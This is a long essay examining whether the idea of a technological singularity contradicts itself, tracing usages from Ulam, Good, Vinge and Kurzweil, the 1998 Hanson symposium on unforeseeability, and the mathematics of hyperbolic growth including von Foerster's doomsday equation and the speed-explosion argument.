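# Is the Idea of a Technological Singularity Self-Contradictory?

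## What people have meant by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a supposed break in history, caused by technology (usually machines more intelligent than people), beyond which nobody can foresee the future. Critics have concluded that the idea contradicts itself, because people who use it are forecasting an event defined by the failure of forecasting.

The word "singularity" has covered several ideas, and whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which one they mean. AISafety.info, an introductory project on the risks of advanced AI, calls the usage inconsistent and adds that people who work on AI safety no longer use the term much. The futurist David Wood (2023), in *The Singularity*, gives an example of especially loose usage. Singularity University, which has offered courses on fast-improving technologies since 2008, applies the word to disruptions of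 single industries, such as digital photography overtaking film.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the version of the singularity that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made popular. One commentator, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguished three claims often grouped under the name. Verticality is the claim that technical progress will at some point become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond the best human ones will come into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know beforehand what happens afterwards. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two claims came true and the third failed, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one whose nature Vinge had got wrong. He thought the question purely verbal, but it matters here because the answer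 determines whose views could be charged with self-contradiction.

### Von Neumann and Good

The use of "singularity" in this sense goes back to an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This, he wrote, "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as people know them.

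Ulam's sentence is a friend's paraphrase of one conversation, and it offers no argument. It is also more cautious than its reputation suggests, since Ulam wrote only that the acceleration looks like the approach to a singularity. Of Bostrom's three claims, the sentence contains only verticality, in that hedged form. It doesn't mention superhuman machines, and Vinge (1993) remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. It doesn't claim unpredictability either, because the statement that human affairs cannot continue in their present form concerns how different later life will be, not what anyone can know about it. A tenant who learns that the council will demolish his house in June knows that his domestic life cannot go on as it is, but he may also have seen the plans for what will replace the house.

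Ulam's sentence doesn't mention comprehension, but later writers have linked it to the idea that progress will become incomprehensible. Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, prints beside it an "alleged" definition of von Neumann's in which progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid and complicated. Vinge later cited Ulam for much the same idea.

What Ulam's sentence lacks is a mechanism, and I. J. Good, a long-time colleague of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, supplied one in 1965. His argument for an "intelligence explosion" is short enough to set out in full:

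1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. (The tacit reason seems to be that people managed to design the first one, and this machine is a better designer than people are.)
4. The better machines can do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

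Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, because an explosion requires further gains after the first better machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who says he shares Good's view, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction and said that each improvement in intelligence must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is one half, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 improvements, and the process dies out. If the average is above one, the total keeps growing until physical limits stop it. Which case holds is a factual question that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle.

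Good never used the word "singularity", but his argument includes superintelligence, and also verticality, since he expected the change to be quick. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, which Wood quotes, he spoke of a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. His argument lacks unpredictability, because he told his audience what would come afterwards. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machine handled the matter. He did not know which. He also thought it more likely than not that all this would begin in the twentieth century. It did not, but the wrong date has no bearing on whether the idea makes sense.

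### Vinge's wall and Kurzweil's period

Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the creation of machines more intelligent than people, and he added the idea that what follows is unpredictable. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) traced the scenario he had been "peddling for a long time" to his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. There he wrote that a stone wall blocks any clear view of the future, and that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a kind of singularity, which he likened to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Nobody can see into it, and what happens there would be far beyond human understanding. As evidence, he observed that a science fiction writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

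Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected technology to produce greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and he named four possible routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so along with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, which he defined as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He used the phrase "opaque wall" in a different passage, about his fellow novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in some detail what technology may do, and more and more of them found that their most diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. They could once have placed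 it millions of years away.

The wall is a stronger claim than the definition. If people must throw out a model, another may take its place. Replying to Hanson's commentators in 1998, Vinge explained that he had chosen the word "singularity" partly because a singularity in physics or mathematics is a place where a simple model fails "and some more complicated description is necessary". A wall that nobody can see through would prevent people from giving even a more complicated description of what lies beyond it.

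Vinge himself speculated about the world after the singularity, so he can't have thought it was completely unknowable. In 1993 he wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, and he compared it to the rise of humankind among the animals. But he also considered human extinction, and a world in which minds of roughly human ability do menial jobs inside larger ones. He suggested arriving at "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world" by thinking about minds that are better than human ones and not merely faster.

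The 1993 paper contains all three of Bostrom's claims, though verticality turned out to be the least important to Vinge. In 1998 he called it just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Hanson quoted the reasoning in full in a mailing-list post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998). Before there were people, life adapted by natural selection, which tries everything out in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, and so adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Machines that run such simulations faster than brains do should produce another speed-up, one that would have the appearance of verticality to anyone on the human side of it. (Vinge, like Ulam, wrote "appearance".)

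The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word a different meaning. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he defined the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and affects human life so deeply, that life can never go back to what it was. A period has a length, so people can live through it and argue about when it began, which is hard to do with a point where the models fail. His definition includes verticality, or at any rate great speed, but not superhuman machines or unpredictability. Kurzweil told his readers a good deal about what would come after it. Wood reads the book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, to mean that people will by then be primarily technological, with perhaps some biological aspects left.

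One of Kurzweil's remarks could suggest that the future is unforeseeable. He wrote that the singularity will transform the concepts people rely on to give meaning to their lives, from business models to death. If those concepts change, a forecast made in today's concepts could be true and still miss what matters. But Kurzweil did not make this change part of his definition, and it would take a further argument to show that new concepts would make the future unforeseeable.

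### Three claims that come apart

Any of Bostrom's claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose that engineers no cleverer than today's build a factory that copies itself, and the output of familiar goods grows a thousandfold in a year before raw materials run short. Growth would be close to vertical, even though nobody had built a better mind and planners had correctly predicted the month it would happen. Vinge imagined something similar when he described rapid progress without superhuman intellect, with a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb.

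Or suppose that somebody builds a machine that outthinks every living scientist, and its owners use it only to design vaccines, each of which still needs ten years of trials. The machine is superintelligent, but progress stays slow, and an ordinary forecast that vaccines will improve about as fast as the trials allow proves correct.

A society's future can be unpredictable without any new technology. If a country chose its ruler by lot every spring and let each one rewrite the laws from scratch, nobody could say what its laws would be in ten years, even if its technology never changed.

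The main charge of self-contradiction applies only to definitions that include unpredictability. People who forecast rapid progress, superhuman machines, or both may be mistaken, and "singularity" may be a bad name for what they forecast, since a mathematical singularity is an awkward thing to find in history. But their forecasts give no reason to doubt forecasting itself. The charge therefore does not apply to Good, to Kurzweil's definition, or to Ulam's sentence. Nor does it apply to John Smart, a writer on accelerating change whose definition Danaylov reprints. Smart expects technology to become autonomous in its own development, or more complex in its mental life than people are, or so quick at improving itself that the process looks instantaneous. He notes that some have also thought the aftermath must be incomprehensible to existing humanity, but he disagrees.

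Vinge's account is clearly open to the charge of self-contradiction. So is Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which makes inherent unpredictability the fourth element of its definition and then immediately addresses the suspicion that this conflicts with its call for urgent action. Daniel Miessler goes further in *What the Singularity Actually Means* and defines the singularity only by the failure of forecasting, so that saying it is close means that people's models of the future are about to stop working. He credits von Neumann with recognizing the core of this idea in the 1950s, but Ulam's sentence does not support that.

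Different accounts of the singularity can also conflict with one another, which is easy to confuse with the charge that the idea contradicts itself. Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought, which the online forum LessWrong lists as Accelerating Change (represented by Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge), and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). He observed that the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Kurzweil, for instance, extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. That fits poorly with Good's expectation of a sudden upswing at that point, and even worse with Vinge's view that nobody could see past it. A person who asserted all the strong claims together would contradict himself, but each definition could still be coherent on its own.

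### Strong and weak unforeseeability

The claim that a singularity is unpredictable has a strong and a weak version. Strong unforeseeability is the claim that nobody can now know anything about what follows the singularity. Weak unforeseeability is the claim that people can now know much less about what follows it than they usually can about the future.

Vinge has made both claims. In Kevin Kelly's *Singular Visionary*, a mid-1990s interview for *Wired*, he made the strong claim without qualification, saying he used the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998 he wrote that people used to doubt that machines could ever match human minds, but that Hanson's commentators mostly attacked the unknowability. He fell back on what he called a mild form of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable,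 which he thought still very credible. He admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had no killer argument for it and found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) makes only the weak claim, that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The word "intrinsically" retains some of the strong claim's force by suggesting that more study would not close the gap, though "less knowable" is still a matter of degree.

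Weak and strong unforeseeability differ more than their shared name suggests. Suppose someone accepts Good's pair of outcomes and thinks them equally likely. He cannot tell his grandchildren whether to expect a life of leisure or no life at all, so weak unforeseeability describes his position well. But he can still rule out a future in which they work ordinary jobs, which he could not do if strong unforeseeability were true.

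## The charge of self-contradiction, premise by premise

An oxymoron is a phrase that joins words with opposite meanings, such as "deafening silence". Writers usually do this on purpose, and the phrase still makes sense. In conversation, people also use the word as an insult, as in the old joke that "military intelligence" is an oxymoron. Anyone who calls the technological singularity an oxymoron presumably means the insult, because "technological" and "singularity" are not opposites. The label is informal and doesn't identify what is wrong with the idea. Critics who spell out the charge tend to use other words. Hanson wrote of inconsistency, and the essayist Vedang Vatsa writes of paradox.

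### Four different complaints

The charge might be that the idea of a singularity is logically contradictory, which means that nothing could fit the description. "My brother is an only child" is contradictory in this way, and we can tell that it is false without knowing anything about the family. If the idea of a singularity were contradictory too, a singularity could never happen, whatever engineers built.

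The complaint might instead concern the people who announce the singularity. A tourist who says in fluent English that he can't speak English has made a self-defeating assertion. What he says is true of billions of people, but saying it in English shows that it is false of him. A speaker's reason for an assertion can also defeat it. If a man warns that nothing in the newspaper is true, and his reason is that he read so in the newspaper, anyone who accepts the warning must reject the reason. If a forecast of the singularity were self-defeating, the forecaster would be in no position to announce it, but the singularity could still happen.

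A claim can also be meaningless, such as an advertisement's claim that a shampoo leaves hair forty per cent more alive, when nobody has explained what that would mean. Riemer and Peter (2026) make this kind of objection in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, a response to a podcast in which Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way. They wrote that asking whether machines or people are more intelligent "does not compute", because there is no single scale on which to rank both.

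But they also argued that Altman was wrong because OpenAI's systems do not exceed human intelligence, and that claim can only be true if the comparison makes sense. Superintelligence also does not require a single scale of intelligence. If one athlete beats another in all ten events of the decathlon, he is the better decathlete however the judges weight the events. A mind that outdid the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work would be ahead of them in much the same way.

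Finally, "singularity" might be a misnomer, but that wouldn't make the thing it names impossible. Lead pencils exist, though they contain graphite and no lead. Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, accepts much of the idea but calls the terminology ridiculous and would rather speak of a revolution, as historians do. He finds Good's idea of an intelligence explosion reasonable, and remarks that "it already has a perfectly good name". He also complains that the word "singularity" has "multiple contradictory meanings", but a word's meanings can contradict each other without any of them being self-contradictory. "Sanction", for example, can mean either to permit or to punish, and both are possible. The misnomer charge also appears in the title of Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. It is the main complaint in Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense* too, despite the harsher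 title. He objects there that what people are describing "doesn't look very singular".

### The main argument

The charge that gives the idea most trouble goes like this:

1. A singularity is an event beyond which people can foresee nothing.
2. Anyone who says that a singularity will occur, and that it will transform everything, is foreseeing something beyond it.
3. So anyone who says this denies what he asserts.

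Even if both premises are true, the charge is one of self-defeat, not logical contradiction. It is consistent to say that a singularity comes in 2050 and transforms everything, and that nobody beforehand knew anything about what would follow. This scenario only rules out a forecaster who knew in advance that everything would be transformed. The argument therefore can't show that a singularity is impossible. At most it shows that people who hold premise 1 should stop predicting what a singularity will do.

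Whether it shows even that depends on the word "nothing" in premise 1 and the word "beyond" in premise 2.

"Nothing" usually means nothing of some particular kind, and it should be read that way in premise 1. A student who says there is nothing to eat in the house may still have a bag of flour. After any event, it will still be true that two and two make four and that Ulam published his obituary of von Neumann in 1958. If premise 1 covers facts like these, then no event could be a singularity as long as anybody could do arithmetic, and the idea would be contradictory. But it is hard to believe that anyone has ever meant premise 1 so broadly.

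Defenders therefore qualify "nothing". Transpolitica, for instance, defines the singularity as having outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee", but argues that people can expect profound changes without knowing what they will be. It compares this to a terrorist connecting a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen.

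The analogy is the wrong way round, because the bomb's timing is unknown and its consequences are known, whereas the singularity's consequences are supposed to be the unpredictable part. Transpolitica's extension of the example is more useful. After the explosion, people will certainly have anguished discussions on social media, but nobody can say with confidence what legislators will do. The same aftermath is therefore predictable in some respects and not in others, which is all a defender of the singularity idea needs to show.

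However, Tyler points out that the details of the far future have always been unpredictable. If the singularity is only an event after which people can't foresee the details, then every event is a singularity, including a football match. The defender has to claim more than that, and can do so by claiming that predictions will be less accurate than usual after a singularity. Suppose that a careful forecaster usually gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right about the world ten years ahead, but expects to get only 55 right about the ten years after a singularity. (Tossing a coin would get about 50.) This weak unforeseeability is a definite claim that could turn out to be false. The forecaster can still be quite sure of a few of the hundred answers, such as whether machines will be doing most of the science.

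The other doubtful word is "beyond". Premise 1 concerns only what lies beyond the singularity, whereas a person who says that a singularity will occur is talking about the event itself. Similarly, a driver can see that fog starts at a bridge without being able to see anything past it. Vinge made the same distinction in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, when he said that people can no more imagine "events beyond this event" than a flatworm can imagine opera.

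Many of Vinge's forecasts in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) are also about the period before the singularity. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work and ideas to spread ever faster. He recalled that when he began writing, radical ideas took decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. A person can predict all of this and still hold that nobody can predict what comes after the singularity.

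But the reply doesn't cover everything people say about the singularity. One of the two parts of premise 2, "it will transform everything", is about what comes afterwards. Vinge's abstract follows its thirty-year forecast with the words "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." That implies some knowledge of what comes afterwards, because it rules out a future in which people carry on running things as before.

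Even the bare forecast that a singularity will occur is hard to limit to the time before it. Parents who know only that a baby is due in May know that there will probably be a baby in June. Similarly, if the singularity is the creation of superhuman minds, a person who foresees it also foresees a world with such minds in it, at least for a while. Distinguishing the event from its aftermath fully avoids the contradiction only if a forecaster predicts when prediction will fail and nothing about what will cause the failure. Anyone who wants to say more than that has to give up the claim that nothing at all can be predicted about what follows the singularity.

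### The 1998 symposium

Hanson put a version of this argument to Vinge. Hanson (1998) explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic properly. He invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, including Hanson and Bostrom, and Vinge replied to each of them. The discussion continued from 6 to 20 September on the open Extropians email list. There Finney (1998) suggested that people might predict a few things about superhuman minds without understanding them, much as butterflies do well to avoid large animals.

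In his own comment, Hanson attacked the "opaque wall" and the phrase "completely unknowable". He wrote that Vinge clearly did not believe this, because Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what things would be like afterwards, and Hanson thought that he did so "inconsistently". Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many smart people who thought about the future, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those of his fans who rebuked anyone trying to go further.

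As it stands, the charge of inconsistency is not yet justified, because people can guess at something without claiming to know it, as a child does with a wrapped present. If Vinge had imagined life after the singularity purely for amusement, he could still have called it unknowable without contradicting himself.

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge also said that speculating about superhumans was fun, but that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly. Speculation can only save lives if some guesses are better than others. Vinge was more explicit in his post to the list on 16 September, where he wrote that his speculations about the post-human environment often led to conflicting scenarios, and that he regarded some of these as more likely than others.

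Considering conflicting scenarios is not a contradiction, just as a person who packs both an umbrella and sun cream doesn't believe that it will both rain and stay dry. But strong unforeseeability rules out ranking the scenarios, because it means nobody has grounds to call one likelier than another. Hanson was therefore right that Vinge did not fully believe his own word.

Vinge supplied further evidence himself by attaching a 1996 scenario to his replies. In it he wrote that the major players in the post-human era would be like gods compared to people, which put the era "in a sense" beyond human knowing. He then described this era, in which thousands of millions of connected minds, many of them superhuman, would merge and divide as their work required. They would compete roughly as bacteria do when they exchange genes, with losers contributing to later solutions instead of simply dying.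 He thought this model fitted the post-human era much better than the usual fear that machines would treat people as people have treated animals. Vinge called the piece one "possible flavor of unknowability" and added "[sic :-]", so he had evidently noticed the problem.

When the commentators pressed him, he reduced his position to two points, which he repeated several times in nearly the same words. The first was that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that once it exists, it will lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

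The main argument doesn't apply to these two points. They drop premise 1, since "less understandable" allows people to understand something. They mostly drop premise 2 as well, because Vinge now called the event plausible if a condition was met, whereas the 1993 abstract had simply announced it. He added that the two points left the form of the post-human world entirely open, and that he enjoyed imagining it, though he usually admitted first that he "shouldn't have any business doing so :-)". The joke makes sense only as a leftover from the strong claim, because a person who holds just the two points can reasonably speculate, provided he isn't too confident about the results.

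Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a discussion, but now concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." Hanson added that Vinge's dramatic opinions about the date and speed of those changes were not part of the concept, and that Vinge wouldn't elaborate on them or defend them. Vinge had escaped the charge of self-contradiction, but Hanson now came close to charging him with saying very little. The claim in Hanson's paraphrase still has some content, because it would be false if superhuman minds arrived and left most of life as it was.

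Vinge went beyond the modest version. In 2003 he told the interviewer Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and that his opinions had not changed substantially since he first used the term. In a 2008 conversation published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), the technologist David Orban observed that a science fiction writer's job is to look past the horizon that, according to the theory, he cannot see past. Vinge replied that he probably believed more strongly than most people that we cannot see beyond it. When Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, asked whether the singularity would be good or bad for humans, Vinge called the consequences "essentially unknowable", then said that they might be extremely positive and that people could influence them.

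So critics who attack the strong claim are attacking a view that Vinge kept returning to, usually with an adverb such as "essentially". The main argument does not apply to the modest claim, which anyone can still hold.

### Forecasting a surprise

In *The Singularity Paradox*, Vatsa (2026) makes a more sweeping version of the charge, that any forecast about the singularity is wrong because forecasting presupposes a level of intelligence that the world afterwards will exceed. But if one forecaster says there will be people on Earth a year after the singularity, and another says there won't, one of them is right. Vatsa's reasoning could show at most that neither has good grounds for their claim.

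Vatsa also makes a narrower, more interesting claim. Some forecasters say the singularity will take the world by surprise, and Vatsa calls every such forecast self-contradictory: "If you predicted it accurately, you're not surprised." A longer, undated version of the essay on veda.ng adds that such a forecast "defeats itself". That description is better, because a surprising singularity is possible and the difficulty lies in predicting one.

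The simplest answer is that Vatsa's claim is convincing only if the forecaster expects to be surprised himself. People who organise a surprise party predict that someone else will be surprised, and they are usually right. Someone who studies AI closely might likewise predict that governments will not foresee the singularity.

Even then it fails, because a prediction can be accurate without being precise. A seismologist may say that a large earthquake will probably hit her city within thirty years and still expect to be surprised on the day it comes. Vinge's 1993 forecast is similar. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that the event which set it off would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". The period from the start of 2005 to the end of 2030 contains about 9,500 days. If the event were equally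 likely on each of them, the chance of it happening on any particular day would be about one in 9,500, so people would have little reason to expect it on the day it happened.

The surprise examination, a well-known puzzle, seems at first to support Vatsa's point. A teacher tells her class that there will be an exam one day next week, and that on the evening before it they won't know it is coming. A pupil reasons that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening Friday would be the only day left and the class would know. With Friday ruled out, it can't be on Thursday either, because the class would know on Wednesday evening. He rules out Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday in the same way and concludes that there can be no surprise exam. The teacher then gives the exam on Wednesday, and nobody expects it.

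Philosophers disagree about exactly where the pupil goes wrong, but the ending shows that a person can announce a surprise and be right. The puzzle also shows what it would take for Vatsa's objection to work. If the week were shortened to one day, the teacher would be saying, "There will be an exam tomorrow, and you don't know that there will." This could be true if, for example, the class doesn't trust her. But if the pupils believe the first half, the second half becomes false, so she can't inform them of both. A forecaster who announced that the singularity would arrive next Tuesday, and that his readers would not be expecting it then, would have the same problem.

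The pupil's reasoning depends on the class being certain that there will be an exam by Friday, and Vinge never offered that kind of certainty. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came outside a range of dates, and he wrote in the same paper that "maybe it won't happen at all". A reader who reached the evening of 30 December 2030 without a singularity would conclude that Vinge had probably been wrong, rather than expect one the next day.

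## What a singularity is in mathematics and whether history could have one

Another common objection is that "singularity" is a mathematical term for something that happens to functions, typically when they go to infinity. Critics say nothing in history can do that, so a technological singularity can't occur.

A mathematical singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving regularly. The usual example is 1/x at zero. When x is 0.1, 1/x is 10; when x is 0.01, it is 100; and when x is a millionth, it is a million. For positive x close enough to zero, 1/x exceeds any given number. At zero itself it has no value, because dividing by zero is undefined, although people often say that it "is infinite" there.

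Some singularities don't involve infinity. Suppose a kettle heats water by ten degrees a minute, starting from 20 °C. After eight minutes the water reaches 100 °C and boils, and its temperature stops rising. A graph of the temperature has a corner at eight minutes, where the slope drops from ten degrees a minute to zero, and mathematicians count such a corner as a singular point. A real kettle comes close enough to this to refute the claim that no real process can have a singularity of any kind, so the critics presumably mean the kind where something becomes infinite.

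### Growth that reaches infinity

A quantity can grow fast for ever and still be finite at every date. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its present size, so dx/dt = kx. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way. The solution is x = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting amount and e is about 2.718, and it has a finite value for every time t.

Hyperbolic growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx². A bank balance would grow this way if the interest rate rose in proportion to the balance, so that twice as much money earned twice the percentage. The easiest way to solve the equation is to look at 1/x, which falls at the constant rate k. This gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). Because 1/x falls at a constant rate, it reaches zero on a definite date, and x grows without limit as that date approaches.

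Here are both kinds of growth with a starting amount of 1 and k = 0.1, so that they begin at the same speed:

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |
| 11 | 3.00 | −10 |
| 100 | 22,026 | −0.11 |

The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years forever. The hyperbolic quantity takes 5 years to double, then 2.5 years, then 1.25, and so on, and these periods add up to ten years. After that, the formula gives negative numbers, which make no sense for most things people want to measure.

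### The doomsday formula

The most famous hyperbola in history describes the number of people, not the power of machines. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Followers of Thomas Malthus believed that famine, disease or war would always keep population in check. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, explains that von Foerster thought people could escape these checks by organising themselves and developing medicines and technologies. If a larger population is better at this than a smaller one, the growth rate rises with the number of people, as in the equation for hyperbolic growth.

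The three authors tested this idea on 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The power 0.99 is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola. At t = 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026, the formula requires dividing by zero.

For the start of 1960, the formula gives 179/64.1, or about 2.8 billion people. The actual population was roughly 3 billion, so the formula was about 7 per cent too low, which was also its typical error over the previous two thousand years. For the start of 2020, it gives 179/6.74, or about 26.6 billion. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, puts the population in 2023 at 8.062 billion. It was smaller in 2020, so the formula's result for that year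 was more than three times the actual population.

The predicted date, 13 November 2026, has passed, and the world's population remained finite, at more than eight billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He added that von Foerster's article allows an error of five and a half years either way. But even if the singular date is moved to the latest point in that range, in the spring of 2032, and nothing else is changed, the formula gives 19.5 billion people for the start of 2023, which is far too many.

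The formula's predictions become impossible well before they become infinite. From about May 2025, it has the population doubling in less than nine months, which would require every woman and girl on Earth to be expecting twins. A day before the singular date, it gives about 62 trillion people, with roughly two square metres of land each. The authors joked that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

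But the formula did well for a while. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) dates its failure to around 1993, when population began to fall behind the forecast. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, says that growth began to depart from the hyperbola in the early 1970s. Both dates can be right, because population was above the forecast in 1960, so growth could slow for years before population fell below it. Cohen told Gibbs that the authors had left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

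Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N, because under hyperbolic growth 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the singular date. Between 1800 and 2000 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. He thinks that growth was much slower before about 1700, and that the use of fossil fuels accelerated it. Extended to 2031, the line would give a population of minus 263 billion, but since 2000 the points have moved above it. Yakovenko therefore added a correction that keeps 1/N above zero, and concluded that population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion and then decline. His correction automatically puts the peak where the uncorrected line reaches zero, so the year of the peak is not independent evidence of anything. But he had a sound reason for adding a correction. The number of people can't be infinite, so the simple formula has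 to fail somewhere near its singular date.

Von Foerster may have meant much the same. MacEachern notes that von Foerster never publicly admitted to joking and defended the article in earnest against critical letters. However, Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says that it was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster wanted both to show how hopeless it is to assume that a population will always follow the same rule and to persuade people to do something about population growth.

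The article's subtitle supports this reading because it makes the prediction conditional. Population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown" for the last two thousand years. Since infinitely many people can't live on Earth, anyone who accepts the conditional should conclude that population will stop growing in the old way before then. Korotayev also reads the article this way.

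A singular date can therefore be informative even if nothing becomes infinite then, because the trend must end by that date. But we can't tell from the date what will replace the trend, or whether anyone will notice the change. In this case, the trend ended because couples had smaller families, and demographers went on forecasting population with other models.

### Infinitely many machines in four years

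The equivalent argument about machines is known as the speed explosion. Yudkowsky gave a short version of it in 1996, and the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the idea in 2010. It goes like this:

1. Computer designers take two years of work to double the speed of computers.
2. At some point, machines that are as good as human designers take over the work.
3. These machines run on the computers they design. Each time computers double in speed, the machines can do two years' worth of work in half the time they needed before.
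4. So the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on.
5. 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4, so infinitely many doublings take place within four years.

The sum in step 5 is correct. If we call the total S, everything after the first term adds up to half of S, so S = 2 + S/2, and S is 4. After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about 34 hours of the four years remain. After twenty doublings they are more than a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. At the moment of each doubling, the speed is 4 divided by the number of years left, so the growth is again hyperbolic.

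Infinitely many things can happen in a finite time without contradiction. A person who walks four miles first covers two miles, then one mile, then half a mile, and so on through infinitely many stretches, yet finishes the walk in a finite time. The argument gives the machines a speed at every moment before the four years are up but no speed at the end of them. This makes its description incomplete, but it doesn't make it contradictory.

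Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would stop the speed explosion before it reached infinity. After sixty doublings, the machines would have to complete the next two years' worth of work in less time than light takes to travel two centimetres. That is too little time to send a signal across a desk, let alone build a new computer.

A much smaller obstacle would also remove the singularity. Suppose the machines think as fast as the argument requires, but a factory always needs one month to make each new generation of chips. The doublings then take 25 months, 13 months, 7 months, 4 months and so on. Because each takes at least one month, their total time is infinite, and there is no date by which infinitely many doublings have occurred. Growth approaches one doubling a month, which is exponential.

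But the machines would still be about four thousand times as fast after five years. Many people who worry about a speed explosion would find that number just as alarming as infinity. Chalmers similarly concluded that even with physical limits, machines might far exceed human speed and intelligence in a fairly short time. The argument's important conclusion doesn't depend on a mathematical singularity.

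### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil described technological progress as exponential, and if he was right, it has no singular date. However, Korotayev found that some of Kurzweil's own data fit a hyperbola better. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil had published several graphs, which he called a "countdown to singularity", showing the major events in the history of the universe, life and technology, and the time from each one to the next. Korotayev analysed a list of 27 such events that Kurzweil had taken from the forecaster Theodore Modis. It runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

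Korotayev converted the gaps between milestones into rates, so that a gap of a hundred years became a rate of one hundredth of a milestone per year. He found that the best fit was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

and that this accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation. According to this formula, milestones were arriving about once every thousand years in the first century AD, and about once every hundred years in 1829. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had missed the pattern. Only a few pages after one of these graphs, Kurzweil explained what a mathematical singularity is and illustrated it with a curve of the same shape.

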